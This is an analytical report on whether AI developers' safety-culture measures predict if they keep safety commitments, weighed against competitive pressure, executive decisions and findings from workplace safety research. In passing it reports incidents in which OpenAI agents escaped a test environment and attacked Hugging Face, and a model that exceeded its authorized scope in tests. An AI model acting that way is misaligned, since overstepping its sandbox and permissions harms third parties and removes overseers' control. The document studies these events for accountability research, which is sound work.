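Suppose two developers make the same promises, and their employees give the same answers on a culture survey. One has a competitor about to release a better model, while the other is a year ahead of everyone. If only the first company cuts its safety testing short, competitive pressure is the most likely cause.

Competitive pressure could explain the whole record of broken commitments, with developers lapsing when a competitor is about to overtake them, whatever their culture. If so, a culture survey will predict very little, and researchers would learn more from the dates of competitors' releases.

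### What companies have written about their rivals

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2 of the framework, that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other developer.

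Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

Under a less conspicuous passage that may matter more, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The passage doesn't repeat the clause's conditions about acknowledging a change or staying ahead of the rival, so a competitor's careless release could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause.

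Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

The new policy describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore made its remaining commitments to delay depend on its rivals:

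- If it has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

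None of these requires a delay in the situation Kaplan described, where Anthropic has close rivals with weak protections.

Both companies evidently expected competition to affect their conduct. It is harder to say whether it caused any particular lapse. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic also gave other reasons for the rewrite, including a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company that had simply lost interest in safety would probably blame competition too.

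### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how far competition alone could push developers to neglect safety. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

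Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the paper's term for how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They start with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

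*s* = μ / (*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1, the probability of disaster is:

| | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more competitors, when there is more enmity between them, or when they know more about capabilities. With two teams and *e* = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if every team also knows the others'. Frontier developers publish benchmark results when they release an AI model, so they are probably closest to the case where every team knows every team's capability.

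In that case, the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3 and *e* = 1. If it chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can win by choosing anything below 0.5, and will do so because it places no value on the leader's success. The leader then lowers its safety slightly to regain the lead, and the second team responds. This stops only when the leader's safety level reaches 0.3, because the second team can't go below zero. The risk of disaster is then 70%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader lapses further when its competitor is closer.

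Every team in the model has the same values, so the result shows that competition could cause lapses without cultural differences, not that culture is unimportant. A lower *e* could represent a better culture. In the table's five-team case, halving every team's *e* doubles their safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming that teams know capabilities with certainty and move straight to the equilibrium. In the model, the race also happens only once, and careless teams lose no customers, face no regulators, and have no small accidents that might change their minds before the race ends.

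The model also leaves out promises, and adding one changes the result. Even if the leader in the example doesn't mind losing, it will keep lowering its safety level, because at every step it would rather win with slightly more safety than let a less careful rival win. This is close to Anthropic's argument. But if the leader can bind itself in advance to complete safety, a case that Armstrong and colleagues don't work out, the second team can win with any safety level just below 0.7 and has no reason to go lower. The risk of disaster is then about 30% instead of 70%.

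A unilateral commitment can therefore make everyone safer in this simple setting, although the company that makes it loses the race. It works only if the company would rather lose than break its word, which depends a good deal on its culture.

### Promises kept at a cost

In a few cases, developers have made at least some sacrifice for safety. If competition always prevailed, no developer would make a serious sacrifice while its rivals were close.

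Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without being sure that the model needed them. OpenAI had released o3 36 days earlier, and Anthropic could have argued that its test results were inconclusive. It applied the safeguards anyway, though it had narrowed the security standard eight days before. It later described the burden of the safeguards as "reasonable" and warned that the burden for more capable models might not be. The case shows that Anthropic would accept a moderate burden, but nine months after applying the safeguards it gave up the pledge that might have imposed a much larger one.

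OpenAI's pauses in 2026 probably cost more. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some work on models that could run code or use the internet. On August 7, it announced a pause in internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

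In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says the suspension came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI made the decision without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

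#### Incidents, rules and reputation

Safety culture may explain these decisions, but so may the incidents that preceded them. OpenAI's August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links the later pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said in August that its changes were not solely a response to the attack. That may be true, but a company with an average safety culture might also pause after its own agents had attacked someone.

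The August pause looks partly like compliance with rules. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards, and California law required the company to follow its framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it when Astra came close. The pause may not have satisfied a strict reading of the framework, because OpenAI paused only some of the work. However, OpenAI only suspected that Astra had reached the threshold, so on a lenient reading it was not yet required to halt development.

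OpenAI's reputation was also at stake. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports Altman's view that the new focus on safety would have drawbacks, but that they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in how US companies develop AI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a staff meeting where Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, after resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers.

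Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run may cost such a company less than it seems if it can use the chips to serve paying customers. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also has a commercial explanation, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority on their systems.

Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced in November, is harder to attribute to a safety incident. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any such incident. Competition was intense, because Google and OpenAI were also releasing new models that month. But no one outside Anthropic can confirm its reasons, and the delay also supported Amodei's public campaign for slower development.

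These cases show that competition doesn't decide everything, but not how much culture contributed, because each company had other reasons to be careful and most of the information about the costs comes from the companies.

A better test would be a burdensome promise that the developer must keep when there has been no recent incident and a rival has just moved ahead. OpenAI may have set up such a test. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI turns this into a commitment, outside evaluators could check whether it still produces the documents when there has been no recent incident and a competitor is close behind.

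### Comparing releases under similar pressure

A researcher testing the two explanations on a larger record has to define competitive pressure before looking at which promises the companies broke. Otherwise, the researcher could easily attribute every broken promise to pressure from a competitor and overlook the same pressure when a company kept its promise.

A simple definition is that a release is under competitive pressure if a rival released a major model in the previous 30 days. The researcher also needs a list of rival companies, and can reuse the rule for identifying major models from the study of system cards.

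In an invented example, companies X and Y have each released 20 models. A release counts as a lapse if the company broke at least one promise connected with it.

| Company | Lapses under pressure | Lapses without pressure | All lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Y | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

X and Y lapse equally often under the same conditions. X lapses much more often overall only because it releases under competitive pressure three times as often. If X had Y's mix of releases and the same lapse rates as now, it would have four lapses, the same number as Y. If Y also had the higher culture score, a researcher who ignored competition would conclude that the culture survey predicts broken promises.

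Real data would be messier. Y released only four models under pressure, and two lapses in four releases are compatible with a long-run lapse rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Comparing releases made under similar competitive pressure removes one source of error but leaves very few releases in some groups.

The 30-day limit is also arbitrary. Claude Opus 4 came out 36 days after o3, so o3 would count as pressure under a 45-day limit but not a 30-day one. The researcher should choose one limit for the main analysis and repeat the analysis with others. When releases are as frequent as they were in November 2026, nearly every model will count as released under pressure, leaving few models for comparison.

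Based on the racing model, analysts could instead measure competitive pressure by the capability gap between a company's best model and its closest rival's. An agreed capability index could provide this figure for every release. Unlike the 30-day rule, this measure would distinguish between a rival that has just moved ahead and one that has released another mediocre model.

Neither definition works well for changes to frameworks. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite took effect 19 days after GPT-5.3-Codex came out and five days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it would qualify as a response to pressure under the 30-day rule. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change long before either release, and Anthropic was preparing for a future race. To classify a framework revision, a researcher would have to look at what the company expected its rivals to do, which outsiders rarely know.

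### When correcting for competition removes culture

Competition is a confounder if it affects both survey scores and whether companies keep their promises. For example, a rival's launch might lead to weeks of overtime, during which staff rate their company's culture lower and the company skips a test it had promised to run. The low score and the broken promise would then occur together even if the culture hadn't changed. The right correction is to compare releases made under similar pressure.

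But some of the pressure on a company may come from its own culture. Its leaders may rush out a model whenever a rival releases one, or promise investors that the company will always be ahead of its competitors. Correcting for pressure that comes from culture discards evidence about the culture, as correcting for ambitious promises can.

This could be true of X, even though the definition of pressure uses only its rivals' release dates. Suppose 20% of the year falls within 30 days of a rival's release. A company that ignored its rivals would release about four of its 20 models in those periods, as Y did. X released 12, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times. X more likely timed its launches to answer its rivals. In that case, the 35% and 20% reflect a real difference between the companies that doesn't show up in their identical rates under pressure.

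The rates within each condition show whether X behaves worse than Y when both are under pressure. The overall rates show whether X breaks more promises for any reason, including its own eagerness to race. A researcher should report both, because they answer different questions. If the survey predicts only the overall rates, the researcher should then check whether companies with low scores choose to release under pressure more often. Pressure that existed before the survey, such as the number of close rivals at the time, is usually safer to correct for, though an earlier decision to race could have created some of it.

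A stronger objection to the correction is that a safety culture exists to resist pressure, as the nuclear definition implies. On this view, lapses under pressure are the main evidence about a developer's culture, and close competition should not excuse X's lapses.

Suppose a third invented company, Z, also released 12 models under pressure and eight without it. It lapsed on two of the 12 (17%) and one of the eight (12.5%). Z and X have the same lapse rate without pressure, so only their releases under pressure distinguish them. If the culture survey works, it should give Z a higher score than X, and the gap in lapses between companies with high and low scores should be widest when competitors are close.

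One reply is that this asks too much of a single company. Regulators hold every nuclear plant to a safety standard, so a plant that shuts down for repairs doesn't lose business to a reckless one. An AI developer that pauses might, and Anthropic argues that the world could be less safe as a result. This is a serious argument about what a company should do, but a developer that only wants to win can make it as easily as one that cares about safety, so the data should still count a lapse as a lapse.

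The company's actions after it makes the argument are more useful evidence. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards and met every condition in its clause about rivals, it would have given way to competition but kept its promise. A company that quietly shortened its tests in the week of a rival's launch would have broken its promise, and its employees would probably know. A survey could ask them whether the company still completes its safety tests in full when a competitor launches first.

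## Separating executive decisions from workforce culture

The employees who answer a safety culture survey usually don't decide whether the company keeps its public commitments. A frontier developer may have thousands of staff, but a handful of executives decide when to release a model, how to divide the company's computing power, and whether to rewrite its safety framework. They can break a promise that most of the staff wanted to keep, so a survey could describe the staff accurately and still fail to predict the breach.

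### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got anything close to 20%.

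According to these sources, the team received far less in the quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

It is less clear that OpenAI broke the promise. One source said the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the rest in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% after ten months, so "never close to 20%" shows a breach only under the first reading. The strict score is "broken", and the lenient score is "not yet due" until July 2027, since OpenAI could in principle give the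 compute to other people working on the same problem. But the team asked for only a fraction of the promised compute, according to a team member cited by OODA Loop, and OpenAI often refused even that. This makes it hard to believe the company was saving the compute for the fourth year.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed about what the company should put first, and that they had "finally reached a breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

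Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They also described an approach that emphasized testing the models under development much more than theorizing about how to make future ones safe. The executives may have disagreed with Leike about which safety research should get the chips, rather than about whether safety mattered, though a change of research strategy would not release OpenAI from its public promise.

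The history of the dispute suggests that the lapse depended on a few people at the top. In November 2023, Sutskever and other board members fired Altman. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after this because nobody left on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. The staff's values can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks, so a survey of them would probably have missed the change. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case Sutskever's loss of influence explains less of the shortage.

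The team had about 25 members by the end. The record shows that some of them objected, but not what the rest of the staff thought.

### Objectors who leave or keep quiet

Leike was one of many safety researchers to leave OpenAI that year. Fortune (2024) named eight other people who had left by August, including cofounder John Schulman. Such departures can raise a company's survey score.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees. Its 20 safety researchers rate its leaders' commitment to safety at an average of 2.0 out of 5, and the other 80 employees rate it at 4.0, so the overall average is 3.6. The leaders then break a promise and 15 of the safety researchers resign. The remaining employees' ratings don't change, but the average in the next survey rises to 3.9 because most of the safety researchers have left. Survey designers can guard against this misleading rise by surveying people who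 recently left and reporting how many people left each team between surveys.

Former employees may not feel free to speak openly. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned, if they criticized it publicly. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He also said OpenAI had never enforced it and was correcting the paperwork. Even an unenforced clause could keep people quiet, so when a company has one, a lack of public objections is poor evidence that its staff agreed with its leaders.

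### What employees' signatures can show

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatures are evidence that concern about the pace of AI development extends beyond a few people who resigned, but they are much less useful for measuring one company's culture.

Suppose a company has 6,000 employees and 300 of them sign a letter. At least 5% of the staff presumably agree with it, but the true figure could be far higher, because people may not sign if they fear their manager, haven't seen the letter, or dislike one sentence in it. The 5% figure also doesn't show where the signatories work. If 250 of them come from a research division of 400, most of the people closest to the technology are worried.

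Comparing companies is even harder. If 15% of a second company's staff sign, they may be more alarmed than the first company's staff, which might suggest a worse safety culture, or they may only feel safer signing, which might suggest a better one.

Signing also doesn't necessarily put an employee at odds with her executives. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for AI development to be paced. An employee could also want the whole industry to slow down but think her own company should keep going as long as its rivals do. An anonymous survey can distinguish these views by asking all employees, including those who didn't sign, about the industry and their own employer separately.

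### California's claim about OpenAI's culture

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. The suit is separate from the Midas Project's allegations under SB 53. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of an "internal culture" that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

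California's complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety. OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and test environments that its models couldn't escape. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

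OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also lists steps he said the company has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework to identify agents that depart from their instructions.

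None of the state's claims has been proved. The complaint rests on "information and belief", and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The International Business Times article explains that these are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of its agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

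Even if the state wins, researchers shouldn't use its description of OpenAI's culture to test whether culture predicts lapses. Bonta infers the culture largely from the incident and OpenAI's behavior around it, so the measure of culture wouldn't be independent of the lapse it is supposed to predict.

The complaint also treats OpenAI as a single actor, so it doesn't identify who was responsible. It blames the company's "decision" to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, which suggests managers or executives were at fault. But it also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Somebody must have seen the signs to ignore them, but an engineer's mistake or a badly designed alarm could explain why they were missed. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. Some staff may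 therefore have wanted more caution than the company practised, though this doesn't show whether they had asked for it or who refused. If the case goes to trial, internal messages may answer these questions.

### What factories show about levels

Workplace safety surveys often measure safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much priority safety really gets. Researchers distinguish organization climate, which concerns top management's policies and actions, from group climate, which concerns how an immediate supervisor applies those policies.

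Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, measured both levels among 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories, with a response rate of 88%. One questionnaire had 16 statements about top management, such as "considers safety when setting production speed and schedules". The other had 16 about the worker's direct supervisor, such as "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule".

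Over the next three months, observers made seven randomly timed visits to each work group and recorded the percentage of behaviour that was safe. A senior inspector separately audited each factory for hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances, whose control depends on top management. These outcomes were measured separately from the survey and after it, as a test of predictive validity requires. The table gives the correlations.

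| Outcome | Organization climate | Group climate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the factory's hazards | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Workers' safe behaviour | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Zohar and Luria found that organization climate and group climate were each better at predicting the outcome that people at that level control. Organization climate also predicted workers' behaviour, but this link disappeared once they took group climate into account. Top management seems to have affected workers' behaviour mainly through supervisors.

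Their explanation is that workers learn whether safety or speed matters more by watching what happens when the two conflict. If a supervisor repeatedly drops a safety procedure when production falls behind, workers conclude that safety comes second, even if official policy puts it first. Workers also get the supervisor's praise and criticism every day, whereas a pay rise that depends on company policy may be a year away.

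An engineer deciding whether to repeat a faulty safety test is in much the same position as these workers, so her team leader's priorities probably matter most. A release date or a compute budget is more like the hazards in the audit. A survey that asks people only about their own teams may therefore predict whether staff run tests properly but not whether executives wait for the results.

This is an analogy with factory work, so the correlations may not be the same at an AI company. The factory figures are also imprecise. With 36 factories, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value from about 0.15 to 0.68, so the difference between 0.46 and 0.20 could be partly chance. Beus et al. (2019) also note that earlier validations of safety climate measures hadn't checked whether answers averaged over a group behave the same way as individual answers. A questionnaire that works for individual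 workers may therefore not work for comparing teams or companies.

Zohar and Luria also found that, among groups whose climate differed clearly from their factory's, 84.2% had a better one. They suggest that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter about safety than the company is, perhaps only while the strictness doesn't cost too much. This would fit the Superalignment team, which was free to care about safety until it needed scarce chips. But the figure is a little puzzling, because workers on average rated their supervisors lower than top management (3.37 against 3.69), and Zohar and Luria don't explain exactly how they compared the two scales.

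### Recording who decided

For each lapse, the researcher records who had the authority to keep the promise, who knew that the company might break it, and who objected and when. The researcher uses these three fields to decide at which level the promise failed, and enters "executive", "team" or "unclear" in a fourth field.

| Field | Compute for Superalignment | Monitoring before the July 2026 attack |
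|---|---|---|
| Who had authority | Research and technology executives, according to Kahn's sources | Not public |
| Who knew | The team and the executives who refused its requests | Possibly the researchers who considered more monitoring important |
| Who objected, and when | Leike, inside the company before he resigned and publicly afterwards | Not public |
| Level | Executive | Unclear |

The monitoring column counts as a lapse only if OpenAI had promised such monitoring. A company that falsely describes its current safeguards has misled people but hasn't necessarily broken a commitment.

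The researcher should fill in the authority field before the promise falls due, using the company's own rules about who approves what. After a scandal, executives and employees each have an incentive to say the other group made the decision. "Unclear" will still be the most common entry, because companies rarely publish internal objections.

Many people remember having had doubts once a decision has gone wrong, so an objection counts for more if it came before the lapse. It also counts for more if the objector had something to lose.

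### Surveying leaders and staff separately

The survey also has to distinguish executives from other employees. If a company surveys 300 people and eight are executives, the executives' answers make up less than 3% of the average, although executives may make all the most important decisions.

Reporting the executives' answers separately helps only a little. If one of eight executives changes her answer from 5 to 1, the average falls by half a point. Executives also know which answers make the company look good, and there are too few of them to give them much anonymity.

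The staff's description of their leaders is probably more informative. A survey can ask employees how far they agree with three statements about the same situation:

- "I would delay a launch to repeat a faulty safety test."
- "My manager would support me if I asked for the delay."
- "The company's leaders would delay the launch."

The first statement is about the employee's own values, the second about group climate and the third about organization climate. A company where staff score 4.6 on the first and 2.3 on the third has a careful workforce that doesn't trust its executives to be careful. An overall average would hide this. Asking what leaders did the last time safety and the schedule conflicted is also better than asking what they would do, although junior staff may not know. "Don't know" should be an answer option, because otherwise people will guess from the company's reputation.

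### Patterns that favour each explanation

With these fields and survey answers, a researcher can compare the two explanations. No single row of the table would settle the question.

| Evidence | Executives caused the lapses | Workforce culture caused the lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Promises that fail | Mostly those only executives can keep, such as compute budgets | Also routine ones, such as documenting tests |
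| Objections | Staff objected before the lapse | Staff knew and could safely have objected, but didn't |
| Differences between teams | Careful and careless teams have similar records | Teams with lower scores lapse more often |
| After a change of executives | The record changes quickly, with the same staff | The record changes slowly or not at all |
| Best predictor in the survey | Ratings of the company's leaders | Ratings of colleagues and direct managers |

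Suppose a company kept 27 of the 30 promises that its teams could keep on their own, but only 3 of the 8 that needed an executive's decision. If who made the decision had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the executives about once in 200 times. This difference wouldn't be enough to show that the executives care less about safety than their staff do.

However, executives tend to make the decisions that require the largest sacrifices. A team can document a test in an afternoon, whereas giving up a fifth of the company's chips affects every product. The eight promises may have been harder to keep, and the staff might have broken them too if they had been in charge. The researcher should therefore compare promises that the panel rated as equally difficult, though this will often leave too few for a firm answer.

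### The view that executives make the culture

Some people would reject the distinction between executive decisions and workforce culture, because executives choose whom to hire and promote, which teams get resources, and what happens to people who bring bad news. On this view, if executives repeatedly put the schedule ahead of safety, cautious employees will leave or adapt, and after a few years the workforce will share the executives' priorities. Any difference between staff who care about safety and leaders who don't would therefore be temporary.

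Research on safety climate supports much of this. Analyses of climate surveys generally find that management's commitment to safety underlies the answers. Zohar and Luria describe leadership as the immediate source of climate, because employees learn most of what they know about an organization's priorities from their leaders. The Superalignment case fits too, since the executives' decisions changed both who worked at OpenAI and what the team could do.

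But executive decisions and workforce culture are partly separate. In the factories, organization climate explained only about 16% of the differences in group climate, so supervisors under the same top management ran their groups quite differently. Executives can also break a promise in a week, long before the workforce has adapted to their priorities.

Staff can influence executives as well. OpenAI's employees helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman within days. They could probably also have made it awkward for the company's leaders to refuse the Superalignment team's requests for chips. They apparently didn't, but this is weak evidence about their priorities, because many employees may not have known about the refusals, and those who did may have wanted the chips for their own projects.

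Lapses by executives should count in the company's main adherence rate, with separate rates for executives and teams reported beside it. Leaving these lapses out would excuse the company for decisions made by its most powerful people, and the public faces the same risk whoever made the decision. If employees' ratings of their leaders predict these lapses and employees' own values don't, future surveys should include more questions about leaders and fewer about employees themselves.

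## Testing whether culture measures predict adherence

Factories, hospitals and nuclear plants that score well on safety surveys tend to have safer behaviour and fewer accidents. The scores are fairly strongly linked to behaviour and less strongly to accidents. These studies measured injuries, observed behaviour and inspection results rather than whether organisations kept public promises, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from an AI developer.

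### Safety climate, behaviour and accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of what makes workplaces safe. It examined how safety climate relates to accidents and injuries, and to safety behaviour such as following rules and reporting hazards. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies of injuries that happened after the climate survey from studies of injuries that happened before it. In the table, "individual" means one employee's view of the climate and "group" means the shared view of a team or workplace.

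| Analysis | Climate measure | Outcome | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individual | Safety behaviour | 31 (15,327 people) | 0.49 |
| Christian and colleagues | Group | Safety behaviour | 10 (598 groups) | 0.51 |
| Christian and colleagues | Individual | Accidents and injuries | 27 (27,639 people) | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Group | Accidents and injuries | 13 (421 groups) | −0.39 |
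| Beus and colleagues | Group | Injuries after the survey | 11 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group | Injuries before the survey | 10 | −0.29 |

Both teams corrected the correlations for random error in the measures, so the figures are somewhat larger than the ones the original studies observed.

The 0.49 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because 92% of the outcome measures in the studies of individuals came from the employees themselves, and someone who rates the climate favourably will probably rate her own behaviour favourably too. The group results are more reassuring, because the correlation was higher when outside observers or records supplied the behaviour data (0.69) than when employees reported their own behaviour (0.59), though the 0.69 is based on only three samples.

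Keeping a promise resembles safety behaviour in that both require people to follow a rule when it would be quicker not to. Accidents involve more luck, because a careless crew can easily get through a year unharmed, whereas a company that skips a promised test has broken its promise whether or not anything goes wrong. That suggests promises should be easier to predict than accidents. However, the workers in these studies controlled their own behaviour, and most employees of an AI developer don't control its release dates. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 between culture measures and adherence seems reasonable, but this is only a guess.

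Some detailed results could help in designing a survey. Individual climate correlated more strongly with voluntary safety behaviour (0.59) than with behaviour the employer required (0.48). The difference could be due to chance, but if it holds for AI developers, a survey should predict their voluntary promises better than the ones California enforces. Beus and colleagues found that perceived management commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries (−0.30). Groups that thought highly of their safety procedures had slightly more injuries afterwards, though this result comes from four samples and may also be due to chance. Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples with 186,440 people and found that a supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry they examined, while the most important job demand differed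 between industries. Questions about support may therefore carry over to AI developers better than questions about particular hazards.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because researchers have studied whole organizations there and some of the outcomes involve broken rules. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed 2,876 survey responses from 63 American sites, or about 46 per site. They compared each site's average score with eleven performance measures, both at the time of the survey and a year later. The measures included unplanned reactor shutdowns, human errors, and complaints to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

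One measure used the findings of NRC inspectors, who can cite a plant for anything from ignoring its own procedures to violating a regulation. An AI developer that ignores its own safety framework is much like a plant that ignores its own procedures, but no comparable inspectors visit AI developers.

Morrow and colleagues expected correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 in size and found statistically significant links with several measures. Eleven measures at two points in time make 22 comparisons, so about one would probably look significant by chance.

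Earlier studies that followed workplaces over time had mixed results. In a study by Neal and Griffin, described by Morrow and colleagues, safety behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate but group climate did not. Another, by Mearns and colleagues, covered 13 offshore oil and gas installations. The correlations were in the expected direction but weren't significant, because 13 cases are too few. A study of AI developers would also have too few cases, since only about a dozen have published safety frameworks.

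### Advertised values

Economists have also tested whether the values that companies advertise correlate with their performance. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2014), the economists' own summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that 85% of S&P 500 companies had a website section about corporate culture. Most of them advertised innovation, and 70% advertised integrity and respect. The economists found no significant correlation between these values and the companies' performance, possibly because values are so easy to claim that everybody claims them.

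Employees' views were more informative than the values companies advertised. The published study, *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), used employee surveys from more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies performed better when their employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. In a draft, Guiso and colleagues also report that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, actually shared.

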